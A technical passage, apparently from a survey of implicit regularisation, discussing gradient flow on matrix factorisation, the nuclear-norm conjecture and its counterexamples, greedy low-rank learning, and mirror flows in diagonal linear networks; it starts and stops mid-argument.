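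A finite gradient step replaces U by (I − ηG)U, and so X by (I − ηG)X(I − ηG), whereas the flow would multiply X by exp(−ηG) on each side. In the diag(2, 1) example with η = 0.1 and r = −2, the step multiplies x_1 by 1.96 and x_2 by 1.44. For x_1 = x_2²/α to keep holding, x_1 would have to grow by a factor of 1.44² ≈ 2.07. These errors accumulate, and X drifts away from the family that the proof relies on. The effect is small in this example, since x_2 still grows more slowly than x_1 and vanishes in the limit, but the proof no longer applies.

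Training X directly avoids this problem, because finite steps keep X in the span of the A_i, which is flat. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that momentum and conjugate gradient methods also stay in that span. The family for the factorised problem is curved, so any method that reuses old gradients will leave it.

### Without commutation

If the A_i do not commute, the closed form fails at its first step, because the derivative of exp(A*(s_t)) is no longer −G exp(A*(s_t)). We can still write the solution as a limit of many short steps. Divide the time up to t into intervals of length ε, and let G_1, G_2, ..., G_N be the values of G in successive intervals. Then X_t is the limit, as ε goes to 0, of

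exp(−εG_N) ... exp(−εG_1) X_0 exp(−εG_1) ... exp(−εG_N).

This is a time-ordered exponential. Its factors cannot be reordered, so their product depends on the order in which the residuals took their values, and the integral s_t alone no longer determines X_t.

A small example shows how the order of the steps can matter. Let A measure entry (1, 1) of a 2×2 matrix and B measure entry (1, 2), so that A = diag(1, 0) and B has 1/2 in both off-diagonal positions. Suppose we apply the exponentials of εA, εB, −εA and −εB in turn. The steps sum to zero, but the product of the exponentials differs from the identity by ε²(AB − BA), to leading order and up to sign. The matrix AB − BA has rows (0, 1/2) and (−1/2, 0), so it generates a rotation. With ε = 0.1, the four steps turn the eigenvectors of X by about 0.005 radians, which in general no single step along a combination of A and B can do.

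The matrix AB − BA is the commutator of A and B. Repeating such loops, and then making loops from the commutators, can move X in further directions. Gunasekar and colleagues note that even two measurement matrices generally give access to every direction, so a history of sufficiently erratic residuals could bring X close to any positive semidefinite matrix. Any proof here must take the residuals into account, because some residual histories would end at interpolants whose trace is larger than the minimum.

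They still expected the conjecture to hold. A loop with steps of size ε moves only ε² along a commutator, so covering a finite distance takes about 1/ε² loops. The residuals in real training change smoothly instead of oscillating this way. They therefore expected the commutator terms to become negligible compared with A*(s_t) as the initialization shrinks, and their numerical checks supported this, both for residuals from actual training runs and for random ones.

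The expectation is reasonable for the early part of training. While X is tiny, every residual is close to −y_i, so G is nearly constant and commutes with its earlier values. The order of the factors begins to matter once X has grown enough to change the residuals. If the residuals then settle near new nonzero values while another eigenvalue grows from almost nothing, this second stretch also takes a time proportional to log(1/α), and the commutator between the two stretches need not become negligible. This argument is heuristic, but it identifies the kind of problem in which the conjecture is most likely to fail.

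### The evidence from 2017

The theorem covers very few problems, so the evidence for the general conjecture came from experiments. All the experiments described here used measurements that do not commute.

The main simulations reconstructed a 50×50 positive semidefinite matrix from random measurements. Gunasekar and colleagues used three set-ups:

- a matrix of rank 2 with 300 measurements;
- a matrix whose eigenvalues decay gradually, also with 300 measurements;
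- a matrix of rank 2 with only 25 measurements.

They varied the width of U up to 50, the scale of the initialisation and the step size, and averaged the results over three random initialisations. With a small initialisation and small steps, gradient descent reconstructed the matrix well in the two cases with 300 measurements, even at width 50, where the factorisation doesn't limit the rank. The nuclear norm of its solution was almost indistinguishable from the minimum.

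A control run started U from a factorisation of the matrix found by direct training. It had the same width and also fitted the data but ended at a poor reconstruction, so the architecture alone does not explain the success.

A rank-2 symmetric matrix of this size has 99 degrees of freedom, so 25 measurements cannot determine it. Gradient descent still preferred a low nuclear norm there, although its solution was useless as a reconstruction. This case matters most for the conjecture, because with enough random measurements the matrix of least nuclear norm is also the one of least rank. (A separate theorem based on the restricted isometry property then guarantees recovery.)

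A second set of experiments covered matrix completion, with observed entries drawn either uniformly or from a power law that favours some positions. These experiments also compared three approximations to gradient flow: a numerical solver for the differential equation, a discretised time-ordered exponential, and gradient descent with small steps.

The most systematic test was an exhaustive search over small problems. A symmetric 3×3 matrix has six distinct entries, so there are 15 ways to observe four of them. For each way, Gunasekar and colleagues filled the observed entries with every combination of ten evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, which gave 150,000 problems. They discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion and ran the differential-equation solver on the rest from random starts. When U started with norm 0.00001 or 0.001, most solutions had a nearly minimal nuclear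 norm, and the deviations were small enough to be numerical error. The pattern was weaker when U started with norm 1.

No set of four entries in a 3×3 symmetric matrix gives commuting measurements, so the search tested the conjecture in cases the theorem doesn't cover. But each problem had only two unknown entries, and the observed values on this grid never differ in size by more than a factor of nine. The search could not have found a counterexample that needs a larger matrix or more extreme values.

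The last test used the film ratings from the first section, a data set called MovieLens 100k, with ten ratings per user held out.

| Solution | Nuclear norm | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Least nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.2880 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.2631 |
| Gradient descent on the entries | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Training the factors gave a nuclear norm far below that of direct training, but about 6 per cent above the minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues describe this run as only a coarse approximation of the flow, because the problem was too large for a finer one. The factorised solution also predicted the held-out ratings better than the solution with the minimum nuclear norm did. If training only minimised the nuclear norm, and the 6 per cent gap came from inaccuracy, this improvement would be a coincidence, but one run on one data set can't settle whether it was.

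### The gaps

Gunasekar and colleagues reported that some of their simulations also showed a discernible gap between the nuclear norm that training reached and the minimum, even when U started with norm 0.0001. They offered three possible explanations: the start was not small enough, the numerical approximation was inaccurate, or the conjecture needed weakening. The example with A = diag(1, 0.9) makes the first explanation plausible. If U starts with norm 0.0001, the product starts with norm at most 0.00000001, and in that example the trace at this scale was still 1.4 per cent too large.

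Arora and colleagues interpret the gaps differently. They note that the gaps appeared where measurements were too scarce for reliable recovery, which is where minimising the nuclear norm and minimising the rank can give different solutions. They believe that plotting a measure close to the rank would have shown the trained matrices doing better than the minimum nuclear norm solutions in those cases.

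Belabbas (2020), in *On implicit regularization*, tested the first explanation directly by shrinking the initialisation to see whether the gap closed. Belabbas used pairs of 4×4 positive semidefinite measurement matrices and measured the gap as a fraction of the range of nuclear norms that the interpolants could have. When the sum of the two matrices had eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 2, the gap seemed to vanish as the initialisation shrank. With eigenvalues 1, 1, 2 and 2, the gap was smallest at a positive initialisation size and did not go to zero.

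Belabbas's analysis suggests that the gap depends on the distance between the largest eigenvalue of this sum and the others. In simulations with 10,000 random triples of 7×7 matrices, the gap fell quickly as that distance grew. Belabbas calls the conjecture "mostly true" but not in its strictest form, and acknowledges that the proof omits some necessary bounds. The simulations with eigenvalues 1, 1, 2 and 2 are harder to dismiss, because a gap that remains as α shrinks cannot be caused by too large an initialisation.

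## The view that training raises the rank step by step

Li and colleagues explain which interpolating solution training finds by tracking the product matrix as it evolves. On their account, the rank of this matrix rises one step at a time until it fits the data. They work in the symmetric setting of the previous section, where X = UU^T, U is square and dX/dt = −(GX + XG), with G the gradient of the loss with respect to X.

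### Growth from near zero

While X is tiny, G hardly differs from its value at zero, as the previous section noted. Let Q be minus that value, so that Q = y_1 A_1 + ... + y_m A_m, and let μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ ... be its eigenvalues and v_1, v_2, ... its unit eigenvectors. In a symmetric completion problem, Q is simply the table of observed entries with zeros everywhere else. The equation for U is then approximately

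dU/dt = QU, with solution U_t = exp(tQ) U_0.

This is a continuous version of power iteration, the standard method for finding the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by that matrix. The part of X along v_i grows like exp(2μ_i t). If X starts at αI, its component along v_1 reaches size 1 at time log(1/α)/(2μ_1), when the component along v_i has size α^(1 − μ_i/μ_1). For α = 10^-6, the component along v_2 is 0.001 if μ_2 is half of μ_1, but 0.25 if μ_2 is nine tenths of μ_1. The closer the two eigenvalues are, the smaller α must be for X to be close to rank 1 at this point.

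The approximation breaks down once X is large enough to change the residuals.

### Full observation

One case remains solvable after that. Suppose the measurements reveal every entry of a positive semidefinite target W* with eigenvalues μ_1 > μ_2 > .... Then G = X − W* and Q = W*. From αI, X stays diagonal in the eigenbasis of W*, and each diagonal entry σ_i follows its own equation:

dσ_i/dt = 2σ_i(μ_i − σ_i), so σ_i(t) = αμ_i / (α + (μ_i − α) exp(−2μ_i t)).

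Each σ_i stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to μ_i at a time near log(1/α)/(2μ_i). The length of the rise doesn't depend on α, but the waiting times grow with log(1/α), so a smaller start pulls the rises apart. For a target with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1:

| α | Time | σ_1 | σ_2 | σ_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 2.6 | 3.99 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 10^-6 | 5 | 4.00 | 1.99 | 0.02 |
| 10^-6 | 10 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
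| 10^-2 | 1 | 3.53 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 10^-2 | 2 | 4.00 | 1.87 | 0.36 |

With α = 10^-6 the run passes through matrices of almost exactly rank 1 and rank 2. With α = 10^-2 the components overlap.

How small must α be? Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, answer this for full observation. They solve the matrix equation exactly for any start, diagonal or not, and find time windows in which X is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best rank-k approximation of the target. If the start is αI, the window for rank k runs from

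log(C/α)/(2μ_k) to log(c/α)/(2μ_(k+1)), with c = ε and C = μ_1²/ε.

In the example above with ε = 0.1 and α = 10^-6, the rank-1 window runs from 2.36 to 2.88 and the rank-2 window from 4.72 to 5.76. Both windows exist for every α below about 6 × 10^-5. When the eigenvalues are close, α must be much smaller. For a target with eigenvalues 1 and 0.9, the same formula gives an upper limit on α of about 10^-19.

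Min and Vidal prove the same for every full-rank start, with constants that worsen as the start becomes more lopsided. They suggest using the windows to decide when to stop training if the aim is a low-rank approximation.

When the whole matrix is observed, however, only one matrix fits the data, so these results describe the order in which training learns the components and cannot show which of several solutions it reaches. According to Min and Vidal, the most general results on this step-by-step learning for matrix sensing come from a 2023 analysis by Jin and colleagues, though it is less explicit about initialization scale and training time.

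### Greedy low-rank learning

With partial observations the components interact through the residuals, and no such formula is available. Li and colleagues instead compare the flow with an algorithm, greedy low-rank learning (GLRL), which builds up U one column at a time:

1. Start with X = 0 and no columns.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of −G at the current X. If it is zero or negative, stop.
3. Otherwise, add a new column √ε v to U, where v is the unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue and ε is tiny.
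4. Run gradient descent on all the columns until it reaches a stationary point, then go back to step 2.

The stopping rule is exact. At a stationary point GX = 0, and the loss F is convex in X, so every positive semidefinite Z satisfies

F(Z) ≥ F(X) + trace(G(Z − X)) = F(X) + trace(GZ).

If −G has no positive eigenvalue, then G is positive semidefinite, the last term is at least zero, and X is a global minimiser. Otherwise, adding a small multiple of vv^T to X lowers the loss. So if some positive semidefinite matrix fits the data, GLRL can stop only at an interpolant.

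In the fully observed example, −G at zero is diag(4, 2, 1), so the first column grows along the first axis and the phase ends at diag(4, 0, 0). At that point, −G is diag(0, 2, 1), so the second column grows along the second axis.

An older algorithm, rank-1 matrix pursuit, picks the same new direction as GLRL but keeps the old directions fixed and refits only their weights, while GLRL lets every column move. Li and colleagues ran one test on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with about a quarter of its entries observed. GLRL recovered the matrix fully, but rank-1 matrix pursuit, nuclear-norm minimisation and gradient descent from a moderately small start all had difficulty.

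GLRL is a heuristic for finding a low rank and does not guarantee the lowest. A phase can end at a local minimum among matrices of rank r even though an interpolant of rank r exists elsewhere, and the algorithm then moves on to rank r + 1. (Some commuting measurements also lead training away from the lowest rank, as a later section explains.)

### What holds for the first phase

The theorem for the first phase assumes that μ_1, the largest eigenvalue of Q, is positive and strictly larger than μ_2. If μ_1 were zero or negative, X = 0 would already be the best positive semidefinite fit. The gap matters because power iteration amplifies directions with equal eigenvalues at the same rate. In the earlier example, where both diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix are observed to be 1, Q is the identity, so μ_1 = μ_2.

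Let W_1(t) be the path of GLRL's first phase in the limit ε → 0, with the clock shifted to cancel the waiting time near zero. This path has rank 1. Li and colleagues take starting matrices X_0 that shrink to zero while v_1^T X_0 v_1 stays at least a fixed fraction of the size of X_0. They call this positive alignment, and αX_init satisfies it for every full-rank X_init. For each fixed t, the flow at time

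log(1/(v_1^T X_0 v_1))/(2μ_1) + t

then lies within a constant times |X_0|^κ of W_1(t), where κ = (μ_1 − μ_2)/(3μ_1 − μ_2). Apart from the time shift, the shape of the start drops out.

The proof relies on a time when power iteration has already suppressed the other directions but X is still tiny and the linear approximation holds. Such a time exists if the starting point is small enough. From then on, the flow and GLRL run from almost the same point.

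The guaranteed rate is slow. In Li and colleagues' experiments, μ_1 was 6.23 and μ_2 was 5.41, which gives κ ≈ 0.06. The initialisation would have to shrink by a factor of about 10^16 to tighten the bound tenfold. Runs that began exactly along v_1 came much closer to the limiting path than runs from random starts of the same size, so GLRL can also simulate an infinitesimal initialisation with little computation.

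A result for each fixed t does not determine where the flow ends, because the conjecture takes training time to infinity before α goes to zero. A further theorem covers one case. If W_1(t) stays bounded and the loss is analytic, as squared error is, then W_1(t) converges. If its limit also minimises the loss over all positive semidefinite matrices, then taking time to infinity and then α to zero gives the same rank-1 matrix. The proof uses the Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the remaining length of a gradient flow's path in terms of the remaining loss, so a flow that comes close to the minimiser stays close.

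### What holds for later phases

If the rank-1 limit does not fit the data, the flow eventually leaves it. Li and colleagues prove that every stationary point of the loss in U is either a global minimiser or a strict saddle, a point with a direction in which the loss curves downward. From a random start, the flow converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. It may stay near the rank-1 matrix for a long time, and it stays longer when α is smaller.

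Their theorem on how it leaves is conditional. Let W̄ be the matrix of rank r at which the flow has stalled, and let v be the top eigenvector of −G there. The flow leaves W̄ along GLRL's next phase if

- W̄ is a local minimiser among matrices of rank at most r, but not a global one;
- the top eigenvalue of −G at W̄ is unique;
- as α shrinks, the flow passes arbitrarily close to W̄ with positive alignment, meaning that the part of X along v is not negligible compared with the rest of X − W̄.

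Alignment is the hardest of these conditions to check. In the first phase it depends only on the starting matrix, so it can be assumed directly. In later phases it depends on the X that the earlier phases produce. Li and colleagues expect all three conditions to hold for generic problems but leave a proof for future work. So gradient flow is proved equivalent to GLRL in the first phase, but in later phases only if these conditions hold.

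The evidence for the later phases is experimental. The experiments used a 20×20 target of rank 3 with 30 per cent of its entries observed, and 20 random initializations at each scale. As the scale shrank, the path of gradient descent moved closer to that of GLRL. It also passed near the same stationary matrices of rank 1 and rank 2 on its way to the target. This is good evidence that later phases can work as described, but it comes from one kind of random problem.

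### A counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture

The first phase is enough to refute the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues. All it takes is a problem that a rank-1 matrix can fit, but only with a large nuclear norm. Li and colleagues use a symmetric 4×4 completion problem with rows

(?, ?, 1, R), (?, ?, R, ?), (1, R, ?, ?), (R, ?, ?, ?),

where R is any number above 1 and the question marks are unobserved. The upper right block has rows (1, R) and (R, ?). This is the 2×2 completion problem from the first section, with 2 replaced by R, in the stacked form that turns an unsymmetric product into a symmetric one.

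A positive semidefinite X satisfies x_11 + x_44 ≥ 2x_14 = 2R and x_22 + x_33 ≥ 2x_23 = 2R, so its trace, which equals its nuclear norm, is at least 4R. The matrix with rows (R, 1, 1, R), (1, R, R, 1), (1, R, R, 1) and (R, 1, 1, R) reaches this bound. For R = 100 the minimum is 400, and this matrix has rank 2, with eigenvalues 202 and 198.

Now follow the flow. For R = 100 the eigenvalues of Q are 100.5, 99.5, −99.5 and −100.5, so the top one is unique. Its eigenvector has the form (a, b, a, b), and GLRL's first phase keeps that form. So X = uu^T with u = (x, y, x, y), and

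dx/dt = x(1 − x²) + y(R − xy), dy/dt = x(R − xy).

At a stationary point, the second equation requires x = 0 or xy = R. If x = 0, the first equation gives y = 0. If xy = R, the first equation gives x² = 1. The only stationary points are therefore (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R).

The path cannot end at (0, 0), because the loss starts equal to its value at that point and then falls. The path cannot go to infinity either. The falling loss keeps x and xy bounded, so a very large y would force |x| below 1. But y² − x² changes at the rate 2x²(x² − 1), which is not positive when |x| is at most 1, so y cannot keep growing.

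The path must therefore converge to u = (1, R, 1, R), up to sign. The matrix uu^T fits every observation and has trace 2R² + 2, which is 20,002 for R = 100. By the first-phase theorem, the flow from αX_init reaches this matrix in the limit for every full-rank X_init. The limit exists and fits the data, as the conjecture requires, but its nuclear norm is 50 times the minimum.

Low rank alone does not determine this matrix. For any nonzero a, the vector (a, aR, 1/a, R/a) also gives a rank-1 interpolant, with trace (1 + R²)(a² + 1/a²). Training finds the one with a = 1 or a = −1, which has the smallest trace of the family. Training does not minimize the Schatten-1/2 quantity, which is about 141 for the matrix that training finds and about 28 for the matrix of least nuclear norm. The Schatten-p quantity is smaller for the rank-1 matrix than for the matrix of least nuclear norm only when p is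 below about 0.15.

Setting R = 100 makes the contrast large but the limit almost impossible to reach. The two largest eigenvalues of Q differ by only 1 per cent. According to the estimate for growth near zero, a run started from α = 10^-8 should therefore still have a second direction about 80 per cent as large as the first when X reaches a size of 50. Reducing that ratio to 1 per cent would require α of about 10^-200. A run on a computer could therefore end far from 20,002 without contradicting the theorem.

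With R = 2 the limit has trace 10 and the minimum is 8, a less striking gap but one that training can reach. The top two eigenvalues of Q are 2.56 and 1.56, so from α = 10^-8 the second direction is still below 0.001 when the first reaches 1. The observed values are not extreme, and the exhaustive search by Gunasekar and colleagues missed this kind of case only because it was limited to 3×3 matrices.

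### A problem that sends every norm to infinity

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) studies a 2×2 matrix completion problem at every depth L ≥ 2. The observed entries are w_12 = 1, w_21 = 1 and w_22 = 0, and w_11 is unobserved.

Every interpolant has determinant w_11 · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1, so it has rank 2 and its singular values multiply to 1. Both singular values are 1 at w_11 = 0. As |w_11| goes to infinity, one goes to infinity and the other to zero. Every Schatten-p quantity is smallest at w_11 = 0, but an interpolant is close to rank 1 only when |w_11| is very large.

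The argument starts with the sign of the determinant. For gradient flow from a balanced start, each singular value σ of the product matrix W, with singular vectors u and v, obeys

dσ/dt = −L σ^(2 − 2/L) u^T G v,

an equation that Arora and colleagues derived. For L ≥ 2 the power of σ is at least 1, so as σ approaches zero its rate of change shrinks at least as fast as σ itself, and it cannot reach zero in finite time. The determinant of W could change sign only by passing through zero, which would need a zero singular value. It therefore keeps the sign it had at the start.

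Suppose that sign is positive. Then w_11 w_22 > w_12 w_21 throughout training, although every interpolant has w_11 w_22 < w_12 w_21. Let e be √(2ℓ), where ℓ is half the sum of squared errors, so that no observed entry is off by more than e. Once e is below 1, the product w_12 w_21 is at least (1 − e)², and |w_22| is at most e, so

|w_11| > (1 − e)²/e.

With e = 0.01, the corner already exceeds 98. Training makes the fit arbitrarily good without ever reaching an interpolant. As the loss goes to zero, the corner goes to infinity, and so does every norm of W, because any matrix norm goes to infinity when one entry does. Razin and Cohen prove this for quasi-norms too, including the Schatten measures with p below 1. Meanwhile, W comes within 3√2 · √ℓ of a rank-1 matrix.

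Shrinking the initialisation doesn't help, since multiplying a matrix by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its determinant. A square matrix with independent random entries, each distributed symmetrically about zero, has a positive determinant with probability one half, because flipping the signs in one row reverses the determinant's sign without changing the distribution. The probability is also one half for a product of independent random matrices if it is one half for at least one of them. A positive multiple of the identity always has a positive determinant. If the loss goes to zero, the probability of divergence is therefore 0.5 or more, depending on the initialisation.

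The theorem gives no bound when the determinant is negative, and the opposite can happen. For example, if L = 2 and training begins from a balanced start whose product is α times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the flow only rescales this matrix. It ends with a zero corner, where every Schatten-p quantity is smallest.

Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss goes to zero covers only L = 2 and a start at αI with α at most 1. In that case W stays positive semidefinite, and a rough calculation for a nearly rank-1 W shows the corner entry growing like the cube root of 6t, so it would reach 100 at about t = 170,000.

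Razin and Cohen rely on experiments for other depths and starts. They trained networks of several depths by gradient descent from near-zero random starts, some balanced and some not, and reduced the step size and the scale until the results stopped changing. The corner entry grew as the loss fell. More depth, balanced layers, smaller steps and smaller starts all strengthened the effect, and the largest change came between depth 2 and depth 3. At each depth, the runs followed a common curve and then left it at different points, which they explain only partially.

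Norms can also grow very large when the zero in the data is replaced by a small nonzero δ. If the other observed entries are z and z' and the determinant starts with the same sign as zz', then every norm eventually exceeds a constant times |zz'|/|δ|, minus another constant. This bound is finite, but it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. With z = z' = 100 and δ = 1, the ratio is 10,000, which is the corner entry of the rank-1 completion in the example of Li and colleagues. The two counterexamples are essentially the same completion problem, and the corner stays finite in their example because the observed diagonal entry is 1 instead of 0.

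### How much the divergence refutes

The divergence does not formally refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, as Razin and Cohen accept. The conjecture concerns only runs that converge to a finite limit that fits the data, and this run has no finite limit. Its formal version also covers only positive semidefinite matrices, and none of them fits these observations, since a zero on the diagonal of such a matrix forces the rest of its row to be zero. Razin and Cohen still argue that their result contradicts the spirit of the conjecture, because every norm grows without bound as training approaches a lower rank.

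The reply does not work against the 4×4 example, which meets every condition stated in the conjecture. But that example does not cover L ≥ 3, and it compares training only with particular measures of size. The divergence theorem covers all depths and all norms, provided the loss goes to zero.

The divergence is also a problem for the exact form of the rank view. GLRL's first phase never finishes on this problem, because its rank-1 path is unbounded, so the theorem about where the flow ends does not apply. Training cannot find a low-rank interpolant here, because every interpolant has rank 2. The rank view still describes the path, since the flow stays close to rank 1 for as long as that keeps lowering the loss.

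Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, still takes the main lesson to be that the bias differs from minimising any norm. Razin extends this lesson to networks with polynomial nonlinearities, whose functions correspond to tensors. Tensors are arrays with more than two indices, and they have their own notion of rank.

### Growth as the mechanism

Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, treat the divergence as an ordinary feature of growth, as in power iteration, where the vectors grow without limit unless rescaled but their direction converges. On this reading, the low rank comes from some directions growing faster than others, whether or not the matrix as a whole converges.

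They built this into a modified factorisation, X = UDU^T, where D is diagonal with nonnegative entries and the Frobenius norm of U stays below a fixed bound. They prove that it has the same stationary matrices X as the plain factorisation UU^T, so any difference in the results must come from the training path.

In their main test, they sampled 900 entries of a 100×100 matrix of rank 3 and gave U all 100 columns. After a million steps, the plain factorisation produced a matrix of only approximately low rank, whose singular values fell off faster when the starting scale was smaller. The step size made no clear difference. The modified factorisation reached rank 3 at every step size and starting scale they tried. A few columns of U grew first while the others shrank to numerical zero, and further columns began to grow once the first few could reduce the error no further. This looks much like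 the phases of GLRL, although Hou and colleagues offer only an informal argument for why it happens.

The theory predicts that the plain factorisation will be only approximately low-rank. A factorisation that starts at full rank stays at full rank at every finite time, and after the first phase the extra directions still have size roughly α^(1 − μ_2/μ_1). In the problems of Li and colleagues, where μ_2/μ_1 was 0.87, starting with α = 10^-8 would leave them at about 0.09.

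## The view that the initialisation decides

The nuclear-norm and rank accounts both describe the limit α → 0, which no actual run reaches. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, the plain factorisation ended with different singular values at different starting scales. The third view centres on this dependence. It holds that the initialisation determines a convex function, and that training ends at the interpolant that minimises it. Depending on the initialisation, this function can resemble the squared Euclidean length, the nuclear norm or something in between.

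Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that this view holds exactly for diagonal linear networks. They also saw a similar transition in matrix factorisation experiments, but the exact results for full matrices are much narrower.

### Two weights per coordinate

A two-layer diagonal network computes β_1 x_1 + ... + β_d x_d, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, β_i = u_i v_i. Let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to β_i. Gradient flow on the weights gives

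du_i/dt = −g_i v_i and dv_i/dt = −g_i u_i.

The sum u_i + v_i therefore changes at the rate −g_i(u_i + v_i), and the difference u_i − v_i at the rate g_i(u_i − v_i). If s_i is minus the integral of g_i from time 0 to t, then by time t the sum has been multiplied by e^(s_i) and the difference by e^(−s_i). Since β_i = ¼[(u_i + v_i)² − (u_i − v_i)²], s_i and the initial values of u_i and v_i determine β_i.

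Start every u_i at √(2α) and every v_i at 0. The product then starts at zero, so α here measures the weights instead of the product. The result is

β_i = α sinh(2s_i), with sinh z = (e^z − e^(−z))/2.

Solving for s_i and differentiating in time gives

d/dt [½ arcsinh(β_i/α)] = −g_i.

This is a mirror flow. Direct training moves β itself along −∇L, whereas here the vector with entries ½ arcsinh(β_i/α) moves that way. That vector is the gradient of the potential

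φ_α(β) = ½ Σ_i [β_i arcsinh(β_i/α) − √(β_i² + α²) + α],

which is called the hyperbolic entropy.

The least-squares argument from the first section applies here. The loss gradient is always a linear combination of the data vectors, so the transformed vector, which starts at zero, stays in their span. An interpolant whose transformed vector lies in this span satisfies the optimality condition for minimising φ_α over all interpolants, and the condition is sufficient because φ_α is convex.

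If α is much larger than |β_i|, the i-th term of the potential is close to β_i²/(4α), so training minimises the Euclidean length. If α is much smaller than |β_i|, the term is close to ½|β_i|(log(2|β_i|/α) − 1). As α goes to 0, log(1/α) dominates, and the potential approaches a multiple of the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values |β_i|. This is also the nuclear norm of the diagonal matrix with entries β_i.

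The table shows the end points for the equation from the first section, now written β_1 + 2β_2 = 1.

| α | β_1 | β_2 | l1 norm | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.402 | 0.598 | 0.447 |
| 0.1 | 0.131 | 0.434 | 0.566 | 0.454 |
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.476 | 0.524 | 0.478 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.498 |

At α = 0.1 the solution minimises neither the l1 norm nor the Euclidean length. At α = 10 the weights u_i hardly move, so β_i is nearly a constant times v_i and training the network is much like training β directly. Woodworth and colleagues call this the kernel regime, and the regime with small starting weights the rich regime.

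### The limit can still depend on the start

If the coordinates start at different sizes, each has its own α_i in the potential. Constant ratios between the α_i stop mattering as α → 0, because only the logarithms matter in that limit, but different powers of α still change the result. If coordinate 1 starts at α and coordinate 2 at α³, the potential approaches a multiple of |β_1| + 3|β_2|. The solution of β_1 + 2β_2 = 1 that minimises this sum is (1, 0), whereas equal starts lead to (0, 1/2). Training already ends at about (0.96, 0.02) when α = 0.01.

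The parametrisation can also change the weights in the ℓ1 norm being minimised. For a network with β_i = c_i u_i v_i and fixed positive constants c_i, a theorem in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* implies that, as the initialisation shrinks to zero with its shape fixed, the solution found by gradient flow approaches one that minimises the sum of |β_i|/c_i.

### The order in which coordinates appear

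Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows*, describe the whole training path from a small initialisation. They measure time in units proportional to log(1/α) and divide the transformed vector by the same factor. In the limit for the diagonal network, each coordinate has a number w_i that starts at 0 and moves at the rate −g_i between bounds at −½ and ½. While w_i is strictly between the bounds, β_i is zero. At the upper bound β_i can be any nonnegative number, and at the lower bound any nonpositive one. At almost every moment, β minimises the loss under these constraints. The loss therefore stays flat until some w_i reaches a bound, and then drops at once.

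This rule differs from greedy low-rank learning (GLRL). Take the equations

β_1 + 0.7β_2 − 0.5β_3 = 1, β_2 = 0.2, β_3 = 0.5,

with half the sum of squared errors as the loss. At β = 0 the three numbers move at speeds 1, 0.9 and 0. Coordinate 1 reaches its wall at time 0.5, and β_1 jumps to 1. The speeds are now 0, 0.2 and 0.5. GLRL always adds the direction with the largest current gradient, so it would add coordinate 3. But w_2 is already at 0.45 and needs only another 0.25 units of time to reach the wall, while w_3 is still at 0 and needs 1 unit. Coordinate 2 appears next.

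The same numbers arise in matrix sensing with diagonal measurement matrices and initialisation at αI. This example shows how the alignment condition in the theorem of Li and colleagues can fail. When the flow first stalls, X_22 has size about α^0.1 and X_33 has size about α, so X_33, the direction that GLRL would choose, is negligible compared with X_22, which training has already enlarged. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* credits Pesme and Flammarion (2023) with finding that greedy low-rank behaviour does not extend to diagonal networks.

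### When is a gradient flow a mirror flow?

The derivation for the diagonal network worked because the order of the gradients did not matter. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* contains the general version. Suppose the trained weights x determine the parameters of interest through functions G_1(x), ..., G_d(x). The parametrisation is commuting if following the gradient of G_i for some time and then the gradient of G_j for some time always leads to the same weights as doing the two in the opposite order. Equivalently, at every x,

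∇²G_j ∇G_i = ∇²G_i ∇G_j for all i and j.

If this holds, and if the gradients ∇G_i are linearly independent and the flows meet a technical condition on where they exist, then the weights depend on the history of the loss gradient only through its integral. The parameters then follow a mirror flow whose potential depends on the parametrisation and the initialisation, but not on the loss or the data.

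The diagonal network meets the condition because each G_i = u_i v_i depends only on its own two weights. *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (Labarrière, Molinari and colleagues, 2024) uses the same condition for diagonal networks of any depth, which a later section covers.

Matrix factorisation does not meet this condition, even when U is a single column and X = UU^T. Following the gradient of X_11 multiplies U by the exponential of a multiple of A, and following the gradient of X_12 multiplies U by the exponential of a multiple of B. A and B are the two matrices in the earlier example of measurements that do not commute, so the order of the steps matters. The product UV^T fails for the same reason.

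A commuting parametrisation is sufficient for a mirror flow. The paper also proves that a slightly weaker condition is necessary, and UU^T violates it. So for some initialisations, no single potential makes the flow of X a mirror flow under every loss, including losses that change during training. This does not rule out a potential for special sets of measurements, such as commuting ones, or a flow that becomes a mirror flow after time is reparametrised.

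### One output and unequal layers

A network with one output needs such a change of clock. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, start from a network with one hidden unit, β = aw, where w is the vector of first-layer weights and a is the last-layer weight. Its gradient flow gives

dβ/dt = −(a²I + ww^T)∇L,

and the imbalance δ = a² − |w|² never changes. If a is much larger than w, the first term dominates and β moves as in direct training. If w is much larger, β moves almost entirely along its current direction. It fits the data as well as that direction allows and only then turns, slowly.

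The tiny network from the section on ordinary regression, where the minimum-norm solution is (1, 0), shows how much this matters. All three runs start from the same function, β = (0.1, 0.1).

| a at the start | w at the start | δ | β at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.01, 0.01) | 100 | (1, 0.10) |
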